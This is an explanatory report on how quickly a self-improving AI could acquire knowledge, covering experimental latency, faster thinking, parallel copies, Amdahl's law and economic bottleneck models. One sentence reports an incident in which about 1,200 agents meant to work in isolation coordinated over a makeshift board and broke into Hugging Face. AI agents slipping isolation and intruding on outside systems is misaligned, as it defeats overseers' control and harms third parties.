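# How fast a self-improving AI could acquire knowledge: experiments, faster thinking and parallel minds

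## What is a seed AI, and why might experiments limit what it can learn?

A seed AI is an AI that can understand and improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, so one improvement may lead to a long series of them. If the series runs fast enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect scientific knowledge to grow very quickly afterward, with cures, new materials and new physics arriving within months or even days. Others reply that knowledge of the physical world comes from experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is, so a brilliant machine would spend most of its time waiting for results.

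The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the phrase "seed AI". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers date it to 1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could presumably do the same. This reasoning applies equally whether each new design takes a day or ten years, so it doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve.

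Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, defines it narrowly as an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. This definition fits present systems poorly, because a modern language model consists mostly of numbers set during training, and improving it usually means training a successor. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the related term "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly, to include an AI that builds an entirely new system and even cases where humans still do almost all of the work.

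It seems better to define a seed AI by what it can do than by how it does it. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require a seed AI to understand its own design well enough to do useful work in an AI laboratory, so a machine that could only run a household would not qualify.

Existing systems do some of that work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development work done by AI systems on their own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The same paper notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark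 scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

### One turn of the research cycle

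Following one piece of research from start to finish helps show where experiments might hold a seed AI back. In an invented example, researchers suspect that one of forty drugs slows the ageing of human cells in a dish, and they want to know which.

| Step | What happens in the example | Time | Thinking or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | Researchers read earlier work and pick the forty drugs | 2 weeks | Thinking |
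| Design the test | They choose doses, controls and a measure of ageing | 1 week | Thinking |
| Build the apparatus | They order the drugs, prepare an incubator and grow the cultures | 3 weeks | Mostly waiting |
| Run it | The cells divide and age | 10 weeks | Waiting |
| Analyse | They compare treated with untreated cells | 1 week | Thinking |
| Share the result | They write it up, and colleagues read and check it | 3 weeks | Some of each |

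In real laboratories the steps overlap, and the last column is only a rough guide. Building an apparatus involves solving engineering problems, which is thinking. Checking a paper is also thinking, so a faster colleague would shorten the wait for comments. A fair way to sort a step is to ask whether it would end sooner if everyone involved thought faster. Cells in an incubator would still divide at the same rate. In this example, faster thinking would not shorten at least ten of the twenty weeks, and probably a few more.

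An experiment's latency is the time from starting it to having its result, which here is ten weeks. Throughput is the number of experiments the laboratory completes in a given time, here forty drugs in ten weeks, or four a week. A second incubator of the same size would double the throughput to eight a week without changing the latency. Loosemore and Goertzel illustrate this with the old joke that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. Nine women can produce nine babies in nine months, which is a throughput of one a month with a latency of nine months.

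Now suppose that one drug works. The laboratory next wants to find out which process in the cell the drug affects, and then to test a new drug that affects the same process more strongly. Researchers must know the process before they can design the new drug, and they can't look for it until a drug has worked. Serial depth is the number of experiments that researchers must do one after another because each depends on the last result. The forty drugs in the opening round have a serial depth of one, since no drug's test depends on another's. The whole project has a depth of three. If every round takes ten weeks, the project involves thirty weeks of waiting, however many incubators the laboratory has.

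More money therefore increases throughput fairly directly but does much less to reduce latency or serial depth. Latency in this example depends on the biology of human cells. Serial depth depends partly on the researcher, because someone with a good enough theory of ageing might guess the process at the start and skip a round of experiments.

AI research goes through the same cycle. The apparatus is mostly code and computers, and many of the tests are software experiments, which run entirely on computers. A typical one trains a small model to try out an idea. Some of the waits are still long. According to Chan and colleagues, the most significant appears to be the full training run, which can take three months or more.

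Ord calls the time AI research takes to go from one system to a better successor the "generation time". It is similar to latency, but it measures the whole feedback loop rather than a single test. He shows that it determines how explosive self-improvement can be. In some mathematical models, capability approaches infinity at a definite future date. That cannot happen if every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, because only a finite number of generations then fit before any date, and a finite number of finite gains has a finite total. With a minimum of three months, there are at most four generations a year. Those four might still bring enormous gains, since the argument doesn't limit the size of each one.

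### Kelly's objection and Sandberg's list

The experimental bottleneck is the limit that the time, cost and number of tests set on research, however good the thinking. In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly made it his main argument against the idea of a sudden transformation, in *Thinkism*. He imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing on the web on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He was mocking a scenario in which such an AI places rush orders for custom proteins and has the beginnings of nanotechnology within days. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief behind that scenario, that thinking about a problem smartly enough is all it takes to solve it.

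Kelly's essay mixes several arguments, including one about missing data. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading everything published so far and thinking about it, because the data needed to identify the correct hypothesis do not exist yet. He also argues that none could study past nuclear fission experiments and have working fusion in a day.

Kelly also makes an argument about latency. Experiments on living things take years, months or at least days, and he says the slow metabolism of a cell "cannot be sped up". His argument about serial depth is that immortality, his example of a really hard goal, would need many generations of experiments on living organisms. He uses physics to show the need for apparatus. Without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new". Kelly expects that computers will one day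 simulate a cell quickly, but somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, whose metabolism would be as slow as before.

The argument about latency is stronger than the one about colliders. It is hard to dispute for any question about what a living thing does over time, at least until somebody finds an earlier sign of the same outcome. The collider claim looks too strong as it stands, because much cleverer physicists might well find something in existing measurements that everyone else had missed. But they would need a new collider, or some other source of observations, to confirm what happens under conditions that nobody has ever recorded.

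Kelly also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He has "no doubt" that a superhuman AI could accelerate science, hopes that the acceleration will be significant, and expects the AI to ask questions no human would ask. He denies that discoveries would come at once, within the first minute or day or even year. But suppose an AI took four years to find a cure that would take human researchers forty. Every one of Kelly's premises could still be true, yet a tenfold acceleration across medicine would be among the largest events in the history of science. Because experiments take calendar time, an AI's discoveries would come more slowly than its thoughts, but that doesn't mean they would come at close to the human pace. Kelly needs them to if he is to tell his readers that they can relax.

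The futurist Anders Sandberg raised the matter as an open question. He had come away from a workshop on intelligence explosions struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement, and by how much they disagreed. Some thought it would outrun society's ability to adapt. Others thought it would go slowly enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. In a post to the Extropy mailing list, which Loosemore and Goertzel reproduce, he asked what would most limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself, and he offered seven candidates:

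1. the rate of economic growth
2. the availability of investment
3. the gathering of empirical information, by experiment or by interacting with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. the demand for hardware against the supply
6. bandwidth
7. delays due to the speed of light

Sandberg did not say which of these limits mattered most. He thought many more could be added and asked how anyone could find out which were the tightest.

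The third item is similar to Kelly's bottleneck, but Sandberg was asking what would slow a machine down in becoming more intelligent, while Kelly was asking what an already very intelligent machine could find out about cells and particles. A machine might become much more intelligent without learning anything about cells.

Loosemore and Goertzel conclude that none of the items on the list is likely to be a significant obstacle. They see no good reason to expect that an intelligence explosion will fail to follow once an AI can understand its own design. They expect a cleverer experimenter to find quicker methods, and they judge that any limits experiments place on speed are some way off. But they predict that the explosion would bring perhaps a thousand years of new science and technology in one year only "assuming that the speed of physical experimentation did not become a significant factor",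 an assumption that Kelly's whole essay disputes.

### Improving itself, learning about the world, acting on it

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the AI can improve itself, whether it can learn new things about the physical world, and whether it can act on what it knows. An early example is *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). Good writes in a single sentence that the "explosion" will come as soon as a machine can design a better machine, and that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology. Even if machines took over those problems, they might still have to wait for experimental results.

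Even if an AI can improve itself quickly, it may not be able to learn about the rest of the world as quickly. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research with biology. An AI agent working on AI can quickly make a change, test it, observe the result and keep what helps, all inside a computer. Progress in biology may have to rely on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. In the same paper, they take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Of these three delays, only experiments limit learning, while the other two mostly delay the use of existing knowledge.

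An AI could learn something long before people could put it to use. For example, it might design a good vaccine in an afternoon, and trials might confirm that it works, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to recipients one at a time. If that took two years, the delay would not mean that the AI had been slow to learn.

The questions overlap in places. An AI that improves only its software needs computer time. To develop faster chips, it has to find out how materials behave, so its self-improvement also depends on physical experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel mention the wait for a silicon crystal to grow before anyone can study a way of making chips from it. Outside the laboratory, Chan and colleagues estimate that the manufacturing and construction cycles for new hardware take years. Learning also depends on action, because a person or machine has to order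 the drugs and fill the incubator.

The rest of this report covers self-improvement and learning about the physical world. It includes action only where building an instrument or running a trial is part of finding something out.

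## How much faster could an AI do the thinking part of research?

In the invented drug project, picking the drugs, designing the test and analysing the cells took four weeks of thinking in total. An AI could shorten those weeks by increasing its serial speed, which is how fast one mind completes a chain of thoughts that must follow one another. It could also use parallel copies, which are many instances of the same AI working at the same time, and pass what one copy has learned straight to the others. People can't speed up their brains or copy themselves, and they share what they know slowly, by talking, writing and teaching.

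### Serial speed

Loosemore and Goertzel consider speed the most dependable route to greater intelligence, because engineers have long known how to make hardware faster, while nobody can be sure of making thought deeper. They point out that neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, through fluid-filled pipes with slow molecular gates. If engineers rebuilt the same design in silicon and copper, the signals could travel a thousand times as fast, a figure they call conservative, so the same thoughts would take a thousandth of the time.

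Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a neuron fires around a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps that each depend on the one before, even if billions of neurons are busy at each step. An ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out about 10<sup>14</sup> such steps in a day.

These arguments show that much faster minds are possible, but not that any particular AI would be fast. The thousandfold figure applies to a machine that works like a brain but has faster parts. A language model works differently. It produces text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of a word, and it generally has to finish one before it starts the next. Each token can take hundreds of billions of calculations, so the model's speed depends on how quickly its chips do those calculations, as well as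 on how fast signals travel.

Loosemore and Goertzel's fallback argument is that an AI unable to improve its software could still design faster hardware. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this, noting that by 2013 Intel's new chip factories had hardly raised serial speeds since 2004. He expected better algorithms to speed up an AI's thinking more than faster chips would.

Loosemore and Goertzel say that a scientist who thought a thousand times as fast as a human could go from high-school physics to relativity in one day. A day at that speed equals about 2.7 years of human thought, but Einstein took about ten years. By his own account, he began to puzzle at sixteen over what he would see if he chased a beam of light, and he published special relativity in 1905, when he was twenty-six. At a thousand times his speed, the same work would take about four days. Reaching general relativity, which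 he finished in 1915, would take about a week from the same starting point.

But Einstein slept, and for some of those years he had a full-time job at a patent office. A machine that ran a thousand times faster and never stopped would do 24,000 hours of thinking in a day, about as much as a full-time researcher does in twelve years. So Loosemore and Goertzel's arithmetic is better than it first appears. Their argument is weaker as a claim about discovery, because most other physicists had the same ten years and did not find relativity. Running a mind faster doesn't help much if it would never have had the idea. The fast mind would also need the equations and measurements that others had published before Einstein began.

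Current language models don't seem close to a thousand times human speed. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. A model that generated 100 tokens a second would run at twelve times that rate. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, that would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours, so the model could be almost four times as fast as the person or take almost three times as long. To be a thousand times as fast as the person, it would have to generate about 28,000 tokens a second, even if the task needed only 100,000 tokens.

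Newer models may waste fewer tokens, and any model gains something by working through the night, but the measured advantage in serial speed is modest and varies with the task. The biggest difference between present systems and people is that the systems can be copied.

### How many copies could one company run?

Loosemore and Goertzel call copying an AI one of the most significant mechanisms in an intelligence explosion. Nobody can copy a skilled adult, so every generation has to produce its geniuses from scratch. But once an AI becomes a world expert in a field, its owners could clone it as many times as their hardware allows. The two worry only about the hardware. If the first such AI needed a whole world-class supercomputer, they think people might build hundreds of those machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

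Companies now run many AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with some independence. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents run. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, its agents had worked less time in total than its humans.

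An agent-day isn't worth a researcher-day, though. OpenAI found that over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI agents were as good as experts, the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher-day. Dividing the daily tokens by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. To allow for error, they vary the tokens per researcher-day tenfold in each direction, which gives a range from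 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI had developed the method the year before, and its results show how much depends on what counts as a worker's day.

| What counts as one worker | Amount per worker | Resulting workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a benchmark run of up to eight hours (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 a day | 20 million |
| Tokens matching the speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 a day | 80 million |
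| Tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of human software work (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Calculations a human brain is thought to perform (Epoch AI) | 10<sup>15</sup> a second | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It mentions only for comparison the brain-based figure, which comes from a method others have used.

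Chan and colleagues say their main assumption is that an expert-level system would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as much to do a day's work, the 20 million would fall to 200,000. The estimate also counts all the computing power OpenAI uses to run its models, including for customers, so the company could run that many artificial researchers only if it stopped serving customers or bought more chips. And the 500,000 tokens are what present models write in a run; an expert-level AI might need a different number to match an expert.

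A workforce estimate also does not measure how fast each copy thinks. Twenty million researchers' worth of thought a day could come from 20 million copies thinking at human speed or from 20,000 copies thinking at a thousand times human speed, and these would not be equally useful.

### Why copies do not add up

Growth economists often write the output of research as proportional to N<sup>λ</sup>, where N is the number of researchers and the exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly output grows as researchers are added. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, and a million copies of an AI make only a thousand times as much progress as one.

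The gain should be measured against the researchers a company already employs. If a company with 2,000 researchers gained the equivalent of 20 million, its research labour would grow ten-thousandfold and, with λ at 0.5, its output would grow a hundredfold. The same exponent turns a hundredfold disagreement about the size of the workforce into a tenfold disagreement about output. A workforce of 2 million would multiply output by about 32, and one of 200 million by about 316.

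The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and estimates for AI research are much higher. Chan and colleagues get a λ of 1.40 by averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures for three areas of the field. At that value, each doubling of researchers would multiply output by about 2.6, and a million copies would do the work of 250 million. Extending the figure that far would be rash. Chan and colleagues warn that past data cover growth of only a few percent a year. They also warn that computing power was rising over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware.

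Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to using any fixed exponent for very large numbers of researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that wants to build robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Yet the formula N<sup>λ</sup> implies that enough engineers could do it. Trammell argues that a project can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment. Better tools for dividing up and combining the work raise that limit, but inventing them also takes research.

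Running more copies of an AI would speed up research less than proportionally, partly because the copies would duplicate each other's work. If a thousand copies each chose at random from a thousand equally good ideas, they would cover only about 630 of them, because many would choose the same idea as another copy. Without a coordinator, real copies would probably cover fewer, since they have the same training and would tend to favor the same ideas.

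Shared blind spots are harder to fix. Suppose each of a hundred independent researchers has a 5% chance of spotting the flaw in an accepted theory. The chance that at least one spots it is over 99%. If a hundred copies all reason in the same way, the chance may stay close to 5%. Trammell thinks Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. He considers the similarity of present AI copies a severe limitation, but not a permanent one. Developers can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can change a brain, so he thinks they could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a team of people.

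Coordinating many copies of an AI also takes work. Loosemore and Goertzel expected this to be a small problem, because research on intelligence splits into so many separate parts. They said communication would be a limit only if AIs sat idle waiting for a free channel. But copies that are never idle can still waste most of the day repeating work they don't know others have done. Keeping every copy informed would take a lot of reading. If each of 30,000 copies posted one 200-token note a day and read all the others, each would have to read six million tokens a day, twelve times what Chan and colleagues count as a day's output. Copies would have to read selectively, and would therefore miss some of what the others had done.

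Large groups of agents can organise themselves to some degree. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't show how efficient this coordination was. People also add delay where they still check the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

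None of these losses affects serial speed. If every member of a team thinks ten times as fast, the team does in one day the thinking that would otherwise take ten. A team of N copies, each s times as fast as a person, therefore produces s × N<sup>λ</sup> times as much as one person, as long as no copy has to wait for an experiment. Suppose the same chips could run either 10,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at a hundred times human speed. With λ at 0.5, the slow copies would produce 100 times as much as one person, and the fast ones 1,000 times as much. This gives developers good reason to prefer fewer, faster copies when the hardware can run either.

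Human science may be a poor guide to λ for an AI. Yudkowsky believes that human science scales extremely badly with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade is worth far more than extra people. This might be because discoveries have to build on one another, in which case copies of an AI would meet the same limit. Or it might be because people need years of schooling, have to explain everything in words, and may hold on to an old theory until they retire. Yudkowsky leans toward blaming human institutions, though he admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. If he is right, λ would be higher for AIs than for humans. Trammell also expects a large gain from switching to machine researchers, but he expects a one-time gain that wouldn't remove the limit.

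### What one copy can pass to another

A language model stores knowledge in its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they contain its general knowledge and skills. The context is the text it is currently working from, such as instructions, notes and results so far. Anyone who has the files can copy both exactly.

Copying the weights gives the new instance everything the old one learned in training, including its mistakes, without further teaching. It doesn't pass on anything the old instance has found out since, unless the context is copied too. Copying also doesn't add equipment, so a thousand copies of a laboratory's best biologist would still have to share its one incubator.

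After one instance of an AI has worked on a problem for a day, its operators can copy its context to start a hundred more from the same point, each following a different idea. No human team can do this, and Yudkowsky illustrates what people lose as a result with a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played against the public over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth player advised. Yudkowsky judges that they played far better than any one of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

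The World Team's players could share their thinking only through speech and text. They could not copy their best player's skill into everyone else, or have one player analyse a position and pass the resulting state of mind to a hundred others, who would each study a different variation. However, Kasparov was apparently reading their discussions during the game, which, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, substantially weakens the evidence.

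Copying one AI into a hundred instances is much easier than merging the hundred back into one. After the instances have followed separate ideas, they have to report in text, and a summary leaves things out, including failures that might have helped another instance. Developers could instead train each instance further on what it had learned, which would put the lessons into its weights. But then the instances would no longer be identical, and copying one over another would erase what the other had learned. To keep both sets of lessons, developers would have to train a single model on the experience of both, which takes time and computing power.

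In practice, agents on a shared project exchange written findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and posting their findings to a common forum. In 800 hours of combined running time, and for about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

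The 800 hours come to about 89 per agent, or less than four days if they ran without a break. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents put in ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap. This is good evidence that a group of agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score. But the comparison is between agents and people, so we can't tell from it how much of the progress came from having nine agents rather than one.

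Trammell says that the value of adding more agents has barely been studied, and he proposes a way to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. They would see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. If a hundred agents made ten times as much progress as one, λ would be about 0.5 over that range. Each agent would need its own share of chips for experiments, because otherwise the test would measure the effect of a chip shortage.

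## If thinking took no time, how much would experiments still slow research?

A team of fast copies could do the thinking in the drug project in minutes but would still have to wait ten weeks for the cells to age. Computer engineers met the same problem when they added processors to a machine and some of the work could not be split among them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is the rule that the part of a process that does not get faster limits how much the whole process can speed up.

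### Deriving the cap

Suppose a project takes one unit of calendar time. Thinking fills a share p of it, and waiting for experiments fills the rest, 1 − p. If the thinking becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s, while the experiments take as long as before. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). Built In's *What Is Amdahl's Law?* gives the example of a program that spends one minute loading data and three minutes processing it. Tripling the processors cuts the total from four minutes to two, which only doubles the speed. However many processors are added, the program can't run more than four times as fast, because loading still takes a minute.

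If researchers spend 80% of a project thinking and the rest on experiments, an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would need 0.2 + 0.0008 of the original time, making the project about five times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast already gives a speed-up of 3.6, and a hundred times gives 4.8. After that, only shorter experiments help much. If thinking were a thousand times as fast and experiments ten times as fast, the project would take 0.02 + 0.0008 of the original time, a speed-up of about 48.

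| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times and experiments 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 48 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 92 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 500 |

In the drug project, thinking took between four and ten of the twenty weeks, so p lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Infinitely fast thought would make that project between 1.25 and 2 times as fast. A project with a p of 0.99 could become up to 100 times as fast. When p is close to 1, a small error in p greatly changes this limit, and p is hard to measure.

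### How much of research is thinking?

The best attempt to measure this is in biomedicine. For *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led from first idea to publication. The projects took 72 months on average, and tasks that the study classes as cognitive took up 52 of those months, or 73%. By Amdahl's law, if that 73% took no time, the projects would go at most 3.7 times faster.

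Eight people are a small sample, and the definition of "cognitive" is broad. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide research into nine stages and count every stage except running the experiment as cognitive, even ethics approval and publication. Yet they also cite a finding that peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it per round. A faster reviewer would save most of the six hours but hardly any of the 17 weeks. The 73% is therefore the share of time that could shrink if journals and ethics boards also changed how they work, and faster thinking alone could remove less. However, the figure also leaves out some time that faster thinking would save, because running an experiment includes troubleshooting.

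The same study describes a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biology that nobody can speed up. If the cognitive work goes 100 times as fast, the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also do the other nine laboratory months of work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months, and the share spent on the biology rises from 8% to 83%. The surveyed researchers doubted that either speed-up was realistic for the core of their work. All seven who answered thought a hundredfold gain in designing experiments was an overestimate, and seven of eight said the same about generating hypotheses.

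Other writers choose very different values of p because they divide thinking from experiment differently. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, assumes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so doing them a hundred times as fast saves less than 5% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% leaves out design and analysis, which are also thinking. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, lists three things that intelligence does little to speed up: running experiments, building infrastructure, and proving that a result holds or a product is safe.

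*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) nearly reverses the split. It suggests that 90% of scientific labour is routine execution, such as running assays and screening compounds, which AI could speed up, and 10% is insight that has to come in sequence, which AI could not. That limits the overall speed-up to about tenfold, which the paper says agrees with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. But research would reach that limit only if the routine work took no time at all. If AI made routine work ten times faster, which the paper calls plausible, research overall would be 5.3 times faster, and the century of progress would take 19 years.

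Even with an agreed definition, p would be hard to measure. The right p is the share of calendar time in which a project can't move forward until someone finishes thinking. Timesheets would overstate it, because researchers often analyse one batch of cells while the next one grows, and that thinking doesn't make the project take longer. The share also varies enormously between fields. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in pure mathematics the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks can all be inside a computer. There, p is close to 1, and the law sets hardly any limit.

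A more basic limitation of applying Amdahl's law to research is that it takes the list of experiments as given. A program has to load all its data however fast the processors are, but a researcher who thinks longer might find that half the planned experiments are unnecessary.

### Trading thought for tests

Economists have a formula that allows for this kind of trade, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let L stand for the amount of thinking that goes into research and K for the amount of experimenting, and set both to 1 at today's level. With equal weights, the pace of research Y is

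Y = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the first term approaches zero, because a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. Y therefore approaches a cap of (½)<sup>1/ρ</sup>. The cap is 2 when ρ is −1, and 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, when ρ is −0.25.

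| ρ | Fastest possible research, with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.25 | 16 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0 | no limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law again, because with ρ at −1 the formula simplifies to 1/(½/L + ½/K), the earlier formula for research in which thinking takes up half the time. Values of ρ closer to zero describe research in which extra thought can replace some of the tests. If the drug team could rule out thirty of its forty drugs by studying their chemistry, the same incubator would have room for three more projects.

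A high cap can also take a very long time to reach. With ρ at −0.25, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies the pace of research by about 8.3, only half of what unlimited thinking would give.

Knowing ρ would help, but the available estimates are poorly suited to this question. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post about AI research, reports that economists' estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those values imply caps from about 2 to about 100, a range too wide to show how much experiments would slow research. The post also gives good reasons to distrust the estimates. They usually come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment changes by a factor of about two, whereas a seed AI might change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. And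 estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because people eventually reorganise the work to use more of whatever is plentiful.

One reader of the post questioned the starting point by imagining that a single slow researcher, Bob, did all of the world's AI research using all of today's computers. By the formula, billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob. That is absurd, since existing companies already progress far more than four times as fast as he would. The equal weights are reasonable only if thinking and experimenting are about equally scarce today, and nobody has shown that they are.

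For science in general, the most relevant estimate is in Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He draws on an earlier study with Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found negative values in every field and about −1 in the median one. The study compared teams made up of different people, so it shows that a weak member holds back strong colleagues. It doesn't show that a slow incubator holds back a fast thinker, so it supports the low cap of 2 less than it first appears to.

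Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. Computers do arithmetic many orders of magnitude faster than people, and economists use them constantly for regressions, but economics has not advanced many orders of magnitude faster. I would find this argument harder to dismiss if it were about more than one task.

But arithmetic is a narrow task, and economists still had to do the rest of the thinking. An AI that did all of the thinking would ease many limits at once.

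### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones extends the same reasoning from two inputs to a long list of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), every task is a "weak link": output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows, even if all the others become infinitely productive. If tasks that now account for a share c of total cost become infinitely productive, output rises to

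(1 / (1 − c))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

times its old level. Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, another way of writing ρ, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is −1, σ is ½, the exponent is 1, and the result is 1/(1 − c). This is the cap from Amdahl's law, with a share of cost in place of a share of time.

The gains can be small. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at ½, making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which making a third of the economy infinitely productive would raise output by a little under a fifth. If thinking made up 80% of the cost of research, unlimited thinking at no cost would make research five times as productive with σ at ½, but only twice as productive with σ at 0.3.

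Their main evidence is a historical estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost. Growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks, because the work people still did by hand soon limited the gains from better machines for the old tasks. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when.

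Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which AI automates the production of ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. Neither simulation measures how much experiments would slow research, because the model produces ideas from the same general pool of goods as everything else and has no separate input for experiments.

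Critics mostly dispute how soon automation will remove the weak links. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier, and so predicts in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes these bottlenecks.

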